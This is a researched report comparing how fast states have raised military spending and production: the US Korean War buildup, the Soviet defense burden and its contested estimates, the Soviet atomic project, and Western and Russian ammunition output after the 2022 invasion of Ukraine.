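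The main shortage was of machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts. A factory with money, workers and steel still cannot make jet engines without them, and new weapons often required special tools that had to be designed first. Machine-tool companies had been doing badly before the Korean War and now had to find skilled workers and materials. A committee of the U.S. Congress admitted that it had not been alarmed at first because it expected the industry to repeat its performance in the Second World War, when output rose more than tenfold in three years. The Office of Defense Mobilization later acknowledged that tool shortages had once again delayed military production.

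Aircraft production fell furthest behind. Time's *Mobilization* reported in late 1951 that the United States would build 3,800 military planes that year instead of the planned 4,500. Companies were still delivering planes ordered almost two years earlier, before the war began. The magazine blamed strikes, a lack of tools and, above all, the planes themselves, since many weapons cost ten times as much as in 1944 and took longer to make.

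The planning was also poor. A year after the invasion, according to Time, the government still had no detailed estimate of the materials it needed or a schedule for deliveries. When an official named Boyer visited the aircraft plants to find out what they could produce, he found that the military's schedules were far beyond their capacity. In one example from Time's *Armament*, he cut the target for a bomber from 20 a month to 15, when the factory was producing 10. The schedules also required more machine tools in the coming year than anyone in the industry thought it could make. Suppliers were making parts months before they could be used in finished planes, which tied up scarce metal. Nathan and Kuznets had warned of the same kind of waste in 1942.

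Strikes made matters worse. In April 1952 Truman seized the steel mills to keep them running during a labor dispute, but the Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so. The strike that followed lasted until late July and reduced steel production by about 20 million tons. The director of defense mobilization expected it to delay deliveries of 20% to 30% of military equipment and 35% of larger ammunition.

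Recruitment was much faster than production. Active-duty personnel rose from 1.46 million in June 1950 to 3.25 million a year later. The December 1950 plan called for 18 Army divisions, 397 major warships and 95 Air Force wings by mid-1952. By the Wilson Center's count, the buildup produced all 18 divisions but only 342 ships and 72 wings. The Navy and Air Force, which needed the most complex equipment, missed their targets.

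### The 1952 stretch-out

In January 1952 Truman decided to stretch out the program. In his new budget, he postponed the dates by which the forces would be fully equipped and asked for less spending authority than Congress had granted the year before. He said in his budget message, published by the American Presidency Project, that this was not an all-out mobilization and that its pace was within the country's economic capacity.

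Officials had a good military reason for going more slowly. They did not know when, or whether, a war with the Soviet Union would come. If they built as many planes as possible for 1953 and the war began in 1958, the Air Force would fight with obsolete aircraft. The mobilization report published by the Office of the Historian describes a compromise. Industry would make a moderate number of current weapons, keep developing better ones, and build spare factories that could expand production quickly in a war. Monthly deliveries and construction would rise from $2.4 billion in March 1952 to about $3.5 billion in mid-1953. Total spending would level off at the end of 1952 for at least two years.

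Critics had complained about the pace well before the stretch-out. In 1951 Time said the program was running at about half speed and that the country would still not be ready for a major war in 1953. Aviation Week (1951) argued that the government had set production goals that industry leaders knew were unrealistic, then undermined those goals by refusing to push the civilian economy hard enough.

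It is hard to tell how much of the stretch-out was a choice. Aircraft makers could not have met the earlier schedules, so their new dates partly reflected delays that had already happened. But the mobilization report also called the strain on the economy "surprisingly small" and said a larger program was economically possible if the military needed it and the public would support it. Shortages of copper, nickel and some other metals would have made a larger program harder. Even so, the peak of 14.1% of GDP seems to have been set more by what Truman and Congress wanted to spend than by what the economy could bear.

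### Where spending settled

Truman's advisers had planned the buildup to last beyond a cease-fire, and it did. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, reduced military spending but did not return it to its prewar level. Defense spending fell to 10.8% of GDP in fiscal year 1955 and stayed close to 10% from 1956 to 1959, twice its 1950 share. It did not drop below 8% until fiscal year 1965. The armed forces still had 2.8 million people on active duty in 1956, almost double the number in June 1950.

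## The Soviet defense burden

The American surges each lasted a few years. The Soviet Union put up to 61% of its output into the Second World War, then maintained one of the world's two most powerful militaries for more than four decades. Its record is the best evidence of how much a state can spend on military technology year after year, though not of how quickly it can start that spending.

A country's defense burden is the share of national output it spends on its military over a sustained period. The most likely Soviet figure for the 1970s and 1980s is about 15%, two to three times the American share. But estimates for 1980 alone range from 3% to almost 25%.

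### The Soviet and American shares

After Joseph Stalin died in 1953, his successors sent millions of soldiers home, and the defense share fell sharply before starting to climb again around the end of the decade. In the table below, the first three Soviet figures come from *Soviet Economic Growth*, Ofer's 1988 survey of Western research. The last is an estimate by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Embattled Soviet Economy*. The American figures are from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), as cited by the economics blog Nintil.

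| Period | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | possibly under 10% | 9–10% |
| 1970 | about 13% | 8% |
| Early 1980s | 15–17% | 5–7% |
| 1989 | 15–17% | 5.5% |

The United States and the Soviet Union may have carried similar defense burdens in the late 1950s. The American burden then fell because the economy grew faster than the military budget, while the Soviet burden rose.

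Whether the Soviet defense share kept rising after 1970 depends on the prices used. The CIA's *Rubles* (1985), a set of papers for the White House, puts it at a steady 13% to 14% from 1965 on at constant 1970 prices. At each year's own prices, it reached 14% to 16% by the early 1980s. The cost of defense goods rose faster than other costs, so part of the increase reflected higher prices rather than more weapons.

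### A budget that hid most of the spending

In the 1970s and early 1980s, the Soviet government announced a defense budget of 17 to 18 billion rubles almost every year. *How Much Did the Soviets Really Spend on Defence?* (Harrison, 2003) calls the 1980 figure, 2.8% of GNP, a transparent lie. Soviet citizens spent more than the announced budget on sugar and sweets in government stores, according to a Hoover Institution article on the secrecy around the budget.

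Two former Soviet officials, Iurii Masliukov and Evgenii Glubokov, explained in 1999 how the government had understated its defense budget. It listed weapons purchases and military research under spending on the national economy, so the defense line covered little more than the upkeep of the armed forces. The government did this to influence arms talks. Soviet diplomats repeatedly proposed that both sides cut their military budgets, and a small, shrinking official budget made the offers look sincere.

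Stalin's government had also concealed military spending before an earlier disarmament conference. Davies and Harrison (2000), in *Defence outlays and defence industry in the 1930s*, found that the military spent 4.3 billion rubles in 1933, while the published figure was 1.4 billion.

Very few Soviet leaders knew how much the country really spent on defense. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, later wrote that only two or three people could see the data, and that even members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, could not.

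### How the CIA made its estimate

Because the published Soviet budget was useless, the CIA built its own from the bottom up. Analysts used satellite photographs and other intelligence to count soldiers, tanks, missiles, ships and bases. They estimated what each item would have cost in the United States and added up the results to get a dollar total, which they could compare with the Pentagon's budget. To find the burden on the Soviet economy, they also calculated a total in rubles, using Soviet prices where they knew them and otherwise multiplying the dollar cost by an estimated ratio of ruble to dollar prices for that kind of good. They then divided the ruble total by an estimate of Soviet GNP.

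The dollar and ruble totals measure different things, and the dollar total was easy to misread. Soviet conscripts earned very little, but the method valued them at the pay of American volunteers, which made a military with many soldiers look expensive. The CIA put Soviet programs at $235 billion in 1983, compared with $204 billion for the United States, but the Soviet government did not necessarily give up $235 billion worth of other goods.

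The ruble total depended on the conversion ratios. The CIA could see a submarine from space, but not its price.

Other researchers tried to avoid the problem by working from Soviet statistics. William Lee, a former CIA analyst, took the total output of the machinery industry, subtracted what civilian buyers seemed to have received, and treated most of the rest as weapons. This subtraction magnifies errors. If output is 100 and civilian use is 80, a 5% error in civilian use changes the weapons estimate by 20%. Harrison notes that Soviet officials worried in 1937 that foreigners would do this calculation, which suggests the idea was sensible.

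### The 1976 revision

By the mid-1970s the CIA's ruble figures, which put the Soviet defense burden at 6% to 8% of GNP, looked too low. That range was close to the American share. But according to the CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending*, the Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one and its military programs were at least as large, so its burden should have been about twice as high. The two shares could be equal only if Soviet factories made weapons far more cheaply, relative to the rest of their economy, than American factories did. An internal Department of Defense (1975) memo called a burden of 10% to 20% much more likely.

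In May 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of the Soviet defense burden to 11–13% of GNP. Noren gives the change in rubles in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*. The estimate for 1970 rose from 29 billion to 40–50 billion rubles, and the estimate for 1975 rose from 34 billion to 55–60 billion.

About 90% of the increase came from new information on Soviet prices and costs, and very little from the discovery of additional forces. Suppose, for illustration, that the Soviet army bought 1,000 tanks that American factories could have built for $1 million each, or $1 billion in all. If analysts believe that Soviet industry needs 0.4 rubles to make a dollar's worth of tank, they will estimate that the tanks cost 400 million rubles. If they then learn that the true figure is 0.8, their estimate of the cost to the economy doubles to 800 million rubles, even though the number of tanks hasn't changed.

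The revision therefore meant that Soviet defense industry was less efficient than the CIA had thought, and that Soviet leaders were willing to sacrifice more for military strength. It did not change the CIA's estimate of that strength. Members of Congress and Pentagon officials mostly took the revision as a reason to distrust the CIA's figures.

Some critics also doubted the official explanation. Lee believed the CIA had been forced to change its estimate after obtaining a figure of 50 billion rubles for 1970 that seemed to come from inside the Soviet government. The CIA replied that it was already revising its prices and would have reached the new estimate anyway.

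The agency soon made a different mistake by continuing to report that Soviet defense spending was growing by 4% to 5% a year. In 1983 it concluded that weapons purchases had been flat since about 1976. Noren writes that senior officials at the CIA and the Pentagon resisted this finding, which came during President Ronald Reagan's military buildup. Soviet defense spending kept its share of GNP only because the whole economy had slowed too.

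### What Soviet officials disclosed

Gorbachev wanted to persuade the West that the Soviet Union was not a threat, and the false budget undermined that effort. In November 1986 the party's Central Committee resolved to be more open about military matters, but agreeing on a number took two and a half years. Papers from the Hoover Archives show that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, chief of the general staff, led the opposition. He feared the true figure was so low that nobody would believe it.

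Akhromeev's worry makes sense because the Soviet military paid artificially low prices. In 1988 it spent 34.2 billion rubles on weapons. The economist Dmitri Steinberg, who consulted Soviet statisticians and defense managers, identified 44.7 billion rubles in subsidies to arms factories and their suppliers. The weapons thus cost the economy about 2.3 times what the military paid for them.

On May 30, 1989, Gorbachev announced a defense budget of 77.3 billion rubles, or 8.4% of GDP. Adding Steinberg's estimate of the previous year's subsidies brings the total to about 122 billion, or 13%. Steinberg put the upper limit for 1989 at 133 billion, and the CIA thought the total might be 130 to 160 billion. Harrison judges in *Secrets, Lies, and Half Truths* that the official figure was probably better than a half-truth.

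Other Soviet figures were higher. Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that he had found military spending to be 20% of GNP when he came to power, but nobody has established where he got that number. He may have used a broad definition of defense. Steinberg reached 20% to 21% for 1987 and 1988 by including items that most countries leave out of defense, such as foreign aid and preparations for wartime production.

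The highest detailed figures come from a document of doubtful origin. In 1991 or 1992 the British economist Peter Wiles received an unsolicited photocopy of a secret report dated January 1981 and signed by B. V. Konoplev, a regional party leader. The report put Soviet defense spending at 165.6 billion rubles in 1980. Harrison removed construction, pensions and rent for foreign bases to match international definitions, which left 138.1 billion, or between a fifth and a quarter of GNP.

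The Konoplev figures look too regular to reflect actual government spending. Upkeep of the armed forces is exactly 40% of the five-year total and weapons exactly 25%, and spending rises by exactly 6.36 billion rubles in each of three successive years. Harrison suspects that the compilers had a true total but only rough percentages for dividing it. He scored the document's authenticity at 21 points out of 40, with none for support from other evidence.

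| Estimate for 1980 | Billion rubles | Share of GNP |
|---|---|---|
| Published Soviet budget | 17.1 | 2.8% |
| SIPRI | 48.7 | 7.9% |
| Soviet budget as revised in 1989 | 48.9 | 7.9% |
| Steinberg | 81.2 | 13.1% |
| CIA | 94 | 15.2% |
| Lee | 93–106 | 15.0–17.1% |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | 96–107 | 15.5–17.3% |
| Konoplev report, adjusted | 138.1 | 22.3–24.6% |

The middle group of estimates, between 13% and 17%, is the most credible. The two estimates near 8% leave out most of the subsidies, and the Konoplev report has almost no independent support. The middle estimates come from several methods, though their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers knew one another's results. The archives have not settled the matter. Harrison (2001) reported that the military's records from after 1941 were still largely closed.

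### How a command economy put defense first

Soviet planners could assign goods to the military, whereas a government in a market economy has to outbid other buyers for them. The annual plan set how much steel, cloth or machinery factories were to produce, but Harrison points out that it didn't fully determine who would get it. A truck, for example, could go to a farm or a regiment, depending on the budget. The leadership first fixed the sums for defense and investment, and households got whatever was left.

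Shortages were common, so a buyer's rank mattered as much as its budget. Defense plants had first claim on good steel, electronic parts and machine tools, and officials could take supplies from civilian factories to fill a military order. The defense ministries also recruited many of the best engineering graduates with higher pay and better housing. The Soviet system kept these priorities for decades, while the American government abandoned the similar priority ratings it had used in the Second World War when the fighting ended.

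The military also had inspectors in defense plants who tested the output and could reject it. This is one reason the Soviet economy made good fighter aircraft but poor refrigerators. Civilian customers usually had to accept whatever a plant delivered, because there was no other supplier and the plant's managers earned their bonuses for quantity.

The government built closed cities for its most secret work. They did not appear on public maps, and nobody could enter without a pass. Residents gave up much of their freedom to travel and talk about their jobs, but their shops had food that was scarce elsewhere. These cities let the state gather thousands of specialists in remote places and keep them there.

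### The atomic project, 1945 to 1949

The Soviet atomic bomb most clearly shows how quickly this system could start a large project. The physicist Igor Kurchatov had led a small research program in Moscow since 1943, with help from stolen British and American documents. Stalin gave it little money until the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Two weeks later he created a Special Committee to build a bomb and put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of it. Boris Vannikov, the wartime head of ammunition production, managed the new industry.

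Beria's committee could requisition almost anything. It took factories, laboratories and scientists from other ministries, and the police supplied prisoners to build the plants. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov not to look for cheap methods and promised to improve scientists' living conditions. Much of the western Soviet Union was then in ruins, and a famine began later that year.

The first bottleneck was uranium. The Soviet Union had very little in 1945, but its teams searching occupied Germany found roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide, enough to speed up the first reactor considerably. The government then opened mines in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. A 1950 CIA estimate put the Soviet atomic project's workforce at 330,000 to 460,000, most of them in mining. The Manhattan Project had employed nearly 130,000 at its peak, not counting the African miners who dug much of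 its uranium.

Kurchatov's team started its first experimental reactor in Moscow on December 25, 1946. A large plutonium production reactor followed in June 1948 in a closed city in the Urals. Its fuel channels corroded, and in early 1949 the managers shut it down for repairs that exposed many workers to dangerous doses of radiation. The plant also dumped radioactive waste into the nearby river. A separate uranium enrichment plant fell behind schedule, so the first bomb used plutonium. The Soviet Union tested it in Kazakhstan on August 29, 1949.

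The Soviet bomb project took four years from Stalin's order to the first bomb. It went from first reactor to first bomb in two years and eight months, almost exactly as long as the Manhattan Project took to do the same.

Soviet scientists had large advantages over the Americans. They knew that a bomb would work, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had given them a detailed description of the American plutonium design. Beria insisted on copying it for the first test, even though Soviet designers thought they could make a better one. Historians often credit espionage with saving one or two years. But spies could not supply uranium, pure graphite or a working reactor. The Soviet Union produced these at about the American pace, despite being a poorer country.

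The project's ruble budget is a poor guide to the resources it used, since it relied on prisoners and on uranium from occupied countries. The case is therefore better evidence of how fast a state can move than of what share of GDP it can spend. It shows that a state can move very quickly when its leader gives one well-defined project first claim on all resources and accepts great harm to the people who carry it out.

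### What the military took from the civilian economy

A figure of 15% understates the strain on some industries. The CIA estimated that weapons purchases were at most 7% of GNP but took more than a quarter of all machinery production. The military also used especially large amounts of high-quality metals, precision machine tools and electronic components, which civilian factories needed to modernize.

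The military's growing share of Soviet GNP seems to have come mostly from household consumption rather than investment. Ofer finds that consumption fell from 64% of GNP in 1950 to 55% in 1980, while investment held steady at a very high 27% to 29% from about 1960. Investment would probably have been higher if defense had taken less. In 1968 CIA director Richard Helms told Congress that Soviet leaders were favoring defense over investment in industry and agriculture, and that growth would eventually suffer. Defense may have hurt the quality of investment more than the amount, because civilian plants got the machines and engineers that the military didn't want.

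Military research also did little for the rest of the economy. Secrecy kept engineers in defense laboratories from sharing their work, and civilian managers had monthly output targets to meet and little reason to stop production to try something new. The CIA's *Many Burdens of Defense* concludes that an effective transfer of research resources out of defense would have required drastic administrative reform, so closing military institutes would not have been enough to raise civilian productivity.

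Computing had most of these problems. Soviet engineers had a working electronic computer in Kiev by 1951 and later built capable machines for missile defense and nuclear research. But separate ministries produced models that could not run one another's programs, and few ordinary enterprises had access to good computers. In the late 1960s the government decided to copy IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first copies came out in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling the System/360's successor. By the 1980s the Soviet Union was far behind in microchips and personal computers.

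The defense burden was only partly responsible for this lag. The military had first claim on the best components, and its secrecy slowed the spread of ideas, but it also paid for much of the computing that did exist. Western export controls kept out advanced equipment, and civilian enterprises that faced no competition would probably have been slow to use computers in any case.

### Whether defense spending caused the collapse

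Soviet economic growth slowed from 5.7% a year in the 1950s to 2.0% in the early 1980s, and the country broke up in 1991. A popular explanation is that an arms race with the richer United States bankrupted the Soviet Union.

Harrison sets out a version of this argument based on a model by the economist Murray Wolfson. In it, the Soviet Union needed minimum levels of investment to replace worn-out equipment, consumption to keep its people loyal and working, and defense to deter the United States. American spending determined the defense minimum. If the American economy grew faster than the Soviet one, the Soviet military had to grow faster than Soviet output, until the three minimums together exceeded what the country could produce.

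In 1985 the CIA expected planned new weapons to push Soviet defense costs up by as much as 4% a year while GNP grew by perhaps 2%. At those rates, a defense burden of 14% of GNP would have taken ten years to reach 17%, which would have been painful but not a sudden crisis.

Events did not follow the model either. Gorbachev chose to cut defense spending, from 77.3 to 71 billion rubles in his 1990 budget, but the economy began to collapse that year. The defense burden had been roughly constant for two decades. There is also little evidence that Reagan's buildup forced the Soviets to match it. American defense spending rose from 5.0% of output in 1980 to 6.3% in 1986, but in 1985 the CIA thought Soviet defense spending was growing by only about 2% a year.

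Falling productivity explains the slowdown better. By Ofer's account, the Soviet economy grew from 1970 on only by adding labor and capital, without getting more output from each unit. In *The Soviet Economic Decline*, Easterly and Fischer (1995) attribute the slowdown mainly to falling returns on new capital and find some evidence that defense contributed modestly. If new factories were yielding less and less, moving money from tanks to factories would have helped less than the bankruptcy theory assumes.

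Defense could still have done harm that these statistics miss, since they can't easily measure what the best engineers would have achieved elsewhere. Ofer counts the growing military share among several causes of the decline. The burden seems to have made Soviet citizens considerably poorer and slowed growth somewhat, but not to have brought down the state by itself.

### A sustainable level

The Soviet Union kept its defense burden at roughly 13% to 16% of GNP for more than twenty years without a major war. That is well above the roughly 10% that the United States sustained in the late 1950s, and it is probably near the upper end of what a large country can manage in peacetime. Unless the Konoplev report is genuine, Soviet leaders never tested a much higher share, so this range isn't a proven maximum. They also governed without free elections and could hold down consumption in ways that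 most democratic governments could not.

Only part of the burden went to technology. According to the CIA, weapons and other equipment took about two-fifths of defense spending from 1965 to 1984, and research and testing about one-fifth. With a total burden of 14% of GNP, that comes to nearly 6% for equipment and 3% for research. These are better benchmarks for a long technological effort than the full 14%, which also paid for soldiers, fuel and barracks.

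The burden estimates are almost no help in judging how fast defense spending could rise. The Soviet share rose by perhaps a quarter of a percentage point a year between the late 1950s and 1970, less than a tenth of the American pace after 1950. But Soviet leaders were preparing for a long rivalry then and had no reason to rush. They could move much faster when they were in a hurry. By Davies and Harrison's count, the number of weapons reaching the Soviet armed forces quadrupled between 1930 and 1932, though from a very low base.

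## Western rearmament after Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The United States and its European allies stayed out of the fighting, but they gave Ukraine weapons from their own stocks and began to rebuild their armed forces. Unemployment was low, and they did not close civilian factories to make room for weapons production. The case shows how fast rich market economies can rearm when they feel threatened but are not at war.

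### Budgets and the NATO pledge

The combined defense budgets of the European Union's 27 members rose from €262 billion in 2022 to €418 billion in 2025 and should reach about €454 billion in 2026, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU defence policy in the spotlight* (2026). They rose from roughly 1.6% to 2.2% of GDP between 2022 and 2025, or 0.2 percentage points a year. By the same measure, American defense spending rose about fifteen times as fast after 1950.

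Poland's defense spending rose faster than the average, from about 2.2% of GDP in 2022 to 3.8% in 2024, or 0.8 points a year. American defense spending stayed near 3% of GDP, although the Trump administration has since asked Congress to raise the annual budget from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

In June 2025 NATO members pledged to spend 5% of GDP on defense by 2035. Only 3.5% of GDP has to go to core military spending. The other 1.5% can go to related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks, some of which governments were already funding.

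To meet the pledge, EU members would have to raise defense spending from 2.2% to 3.5% of GDP in ten years. That is only 0.13 percentage points a year, which is slower than their pace since 2022 and about the same as NASA's during the Apollo buildup. NATO also has a poor record with distant deadlines. Its members agreed in 2014 to spend 2% of GDP within a decade, but most did little until Russia invaded, and the last EU members of NATO reached 2% only in 2025. The European Court of Auditors criticizes such targets for measuring what governments spend and not what they get for it.

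### Germany's special fund

Three days after the invasion, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a €100 billion special fund for the German armed forces. Germany's constitutional "debt brake" limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of GDP, so parliament had to amend the constitution to let the fund borrow. It did so within about four months.

The fund was equal to about 2.5% of Germany's GDP in 2022, but the government spread the money over six years:

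| Year | Under contract by year-end | Paid during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about €10 billion | nothing |
| 2023 | about two-thirds of the fund | about €6 billion |
| 2024 | nearly all of the fund | about €17 billion |
| 2025 | – | about €24 billion (budgeted) |
| 2026 | – | about €25 billion (budgeted) |
| 2027 | – | about €27 billion (planned) |

Early in 2023 Eva Högl, the German parliament's commissioner for the armed forces, complained that not a cent of Germany's special defense fund had reached the troops. The Defense Ministry first had to choose equipment and negotiate contracts, and a parliamentary committee had to approve every purchase above €25 million. Large early orders were for American F-35 fighters and Chinook helicopters, which take years to build. In 2024 almost all the money was already under contract, but payments that year came to only 0.4% of GDP.

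The fund also replaced some growth in the regular defense budget, which stayed at €50 to €52 billion from 2022 to 2024 despite high inflation. Even so, total German defense spending reached €90.6 billion, or 2.1% of GDP, in 2024 by the auditors' count, up from about 1.5% two years earlier.

A fixed sum that would run out in 2027 gave arms companies little reason to build factories that would need orders for decades. In March 2025 Germany's parliament removed the main legal limit on borrowing for defense by exempting defense spending above 1% of GDP from the debt brake. The government can now borrow as much for defense as parliament approves and lenders will provide. Even so, a plan from July 2025 would raise core defense spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2029, an increase of about 0.3 percentage points a year from 2024. The American increase after 1950 was ten times as fast.

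The EU also gave its member governments more room to borrow. By mid-2026, 18 of them, including Germany, had used a clause that lets them exceed the EU's budget limits by up to 1.5% of GDP a year for defense. The EU is also lending members up to €150 billion for weapons.

### American shell production

The 155 mm artillery shell, named for its diameter, is a standard round for Western howitzers and a simple weapon by modern standards. One plant forges the steel body, another fills it with explosive, and others make the propellant charge that fires the shell and the fuze that detonates it.

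In 2022 Ukraine was firing 6,000 to 8,000 shells a day. American and EU factories together made about a week's supply each month.

| Year | United States, rounds a month | Europe, outside estimates | Europe, official figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14,500 (February) | – | 25,000–33,000 |
| 2023 | 28,000 (November) | – | – |
| 2024 | 30,000 (April) | at most 50,000 | 117,000–142,000 (capacity by year-end) |
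| 2025 | 40,000 (June) | – | 167,000 (capacity expected by year-end) |
| 2026 | 36,000 (March) | – | more than 167,000 (February) |

European figures in the table are annual totals divided by twelve.

The US Army doubled its artillery shell output in less than two years, mostly by running existing plants more intensively. The forge in Scranton, Pennsylvania, went from one shift to three, according to Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025). Hurd's *Strengthened Army industrial base doubles artillery production* (2023) also credits new buildings, equipment and automation.

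Further growth required new plants and more money. In February 2024 the Army set targets of 60,000 shells a month for that October, 75,000 for April 2025 and 100,000 for October 2025. Its chief weapons buyer, Doug Bush, had warned in November 2023 that it could not reach 100,000 unless Congress passed a pending request for $3.1 billion (Roaten 2023). Congress did not act until April 2024, when it provided about $6 billion for shells, Defense Daily reported. This was roughly double the Army's request but only 0.02% of American GDP.

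The US Army missed all three of its targets for 155mm shell production. In March 2026 it was making 36,000 shells a month, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, as reported in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). Output had grown by about 25% a year since the invasion, well below the 70% a year that *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates for American and EU shell production combined.

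The inspector general traced the shortfall to the steel bodies:

| Plant | Planned bodies a month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Ontario | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |

The 36,000 figure equals the output of the two Pennsylvania plants, so it may leave out shells with Canadian bodies. That could explain why it is lower than the 40,000 the Army reported in June 2025.

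The plant in Mesquite was the most expensive failure. By 2022 General Dynamics was the only American producer of 155 mm shell bodies, according to a ProPublica investigation. It proposed to buy a production line from Repkon, a Turkish company, instead of copying the traditional forging method from Scranton, because Repkon's machinery was already available. But Repkon had designed the line for an older shell made from a different steel. The Army knew the method was unproven but ordered three lines without competitive bids, under emergency rules that Congress had loosened to save time.

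General Dynamics received the first contract in November 2022 and opened the plant in May 2024. Robots caught fire, presses misshaped nearly every shell, and the company missed eight deadlines. In August 2025 the Army stopped work on two of the three lines. The Army told ProPublica that it had paid $533 million, while the inspector general put the cost at $469 million. General Dynamics says the investigation mischaracterizes what happened. The company is now investing its own money in the plant. It is also replacing the Turkish equipment, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman, 2026).

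The Army now plans to get 20,000 shell bodies a month from Mesquite and 9,000 from other suppliers by December 2028. If the other three plants also meet their goals, the total would reach 100,000 a month, more than three years late. The Army expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, about twice the number of bodies those three plants could supply. American planners made a similar mistake in 1942, when tank production was at risk of exceeding the supply of guns.

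Explosives are another weak point. The United States has not made its own TNT since 1986 and had been buying it from countries including Ukraine and Russia. The Army has found new foreign suppliers and is paying for domestic plants. Planning also falls short. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the Pentagon had no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to requirements (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

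### European shell production

In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million rounds within 12 months. They delivered the millionth in November 2024, eight months late. The promise was a poor measure of production because governments counted missiles and rounds from their existing stocks toward it.

The EU offered manufacturers only €500 million to expand, and it did not choose the 31 projects to fund until March 2024, the month of its deadline. According to the Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*, EU defense commissioner Andrius Kubilius said in December 2024 that governments were not ordering enough and that manufacturers needed long-term contracts before they would expand.

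European shell output is hard to establish because officials often quote capacity, meaning what plants could make if everything worked. In mid-2024 the European Commission said industry would be able to make 1.4 to 1.7 million shells a year by the end of that year. Reporters in several countries put actual production at about a third of that, or 600,000 at most (Šotová, Barca and Flis 2024).

Estimates of Europe's shell production still conflict. Kubilius said in February 2026 that production had passed two million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). But three months earlier, a Polish newspaper had expected Europe to reach that level only in 2027, according to Polskie Radio's *Europe’s 155mm shell output seen hitting 2 million in 2027* (2025). Europe has almost certainly increased production by more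 than the United States has, but it is safer to treat two million as annual capacity than as the number of shells delivered.

Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), which tracks the industry plant by plant, describes delays at Rheinmetall, the largest German arms maker. Rheinmetall opened a big shell plant at Unterlüß in August 2025 but did not send the first shells from it to Ukraine until July 2026, and then only a low five-figure number. The company had planned to make 1.5 million shells a year by 2027 but has moved that date to 2030.

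Großwald concludes that Europe can forge shell bodies faster than it can make the chemicals to fill and fire them. The Polish company Nitro-Chem makes about 10,000 tons of TNT a year, enough to fill about 900,000 standard American shells at nearly 11 kilograms each, but it also supplies the US military. Propellant depends on nitrocellulose and nitroglycerin, which both require concentrated nitric acid. Britain has so little of this industry left that in July 2026 it was still funding studies of where to build at least six new factories.

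### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine had to spend a far larger share of its GDP than Western countries did. SIPRI estimates that its military spending rose from about 3% of GDP in 2021 to 37% in 2023, then fell to 34% in 2024. The rise to 2023, 17 points a year, was close to the American pace after Pearl Harbor. Part of it came from GDP falling by more than a quarter in 2022, and Ukraine could sustain the spending only because foreign governments covered much of its civilian budget. The EU and its members also provided about €75 billion in military support from 2022 to 2025.

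Ukraine's most striking industrial success is in small drones. Volunteers and new companies began assembling them in workshops from cheap, mostly Chinese parts. A pilot steers the most common type into its target by video link. Denain and Rivière report that production of these drones started without traditional factories and grew to more than two million a year. Ukraine's defense ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025.

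Production of these drones could grow quickly because they cost a few hundred dollars each and a workshop could start making them with hand tools and imported motors, batteries and circuit boards. Hundreds of companies could try different designs, and soldiers quickly told them what worked. By contrast, a shell plant needs forges and furnaces, and an explosives plant needs safety permits and a wide empty area around it. The drones also needed explosive charges, so Ukraine still depended on the supply chain for explosives.

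Russia spent a far smaller share of its GDP on the war than Ukraine did. SIPRI estimates that Russian military spending was 7.1% of GDP in 2024, about double the 2021 share and about half the Soviet share in the 1970s and 1980s. The share rose by a little over one percentage point a year from 2021 to 2024.

Russian factories increased ammunition production much faster than Western ones. They made about 400,000 artillery rounds in 2021, 3.5 million in 2023, 4.5 million in 2024 and 7 million in 2025, according to Estonian intelligence estimates reported in Euromaidan Press' *Russian shell production reaches 7 million annually, 17 times pre-invasion levels*. These totals include mortar, tank and rocket rounds, so they are not comparable with Western counts of 155 mm shells. Howitzer shells made up just under half of the 2025 total.

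The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts* attributes the early growth mainly to Russia restarting idle plants and the later growth to large new investments. The 2025 rounds cost about 1 trillion rubles, or roughly 0.5% of Russian GDP. State-owned suppliers kept prices low by giving up profits and relying on subsidies, so the full cost was higher.

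### Weak demand or lost capacity

There are two common explanations for the slow Western response. One is that governments did not commit to buying enough for long enough, so companies refused to build plants that might soon sit idle. The other is that the West had lost the factories, suppliers and skilled workers it needed, so even large orders could not produce shells quickly. Both fit the low output of 2022 and 2023, when orders were small and plants were old.

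The American record after April 2024 is better evidence of whether weak demand was the main problem. By then Congress had provided twice the money the Army wanted, yet monthly output grew only from about 30,000 shells to between 36,000 and 40,000 over the next two years. If weak demand had been the main problem, production should have risen much more. Careless contracting caused much of Mesquite's failure, but Scranton and Ingersoll were also 25,000 shells a month below their goals. The Army had accepted the risky Turkish machines partly because new conventional equipment would have taken longer to get.

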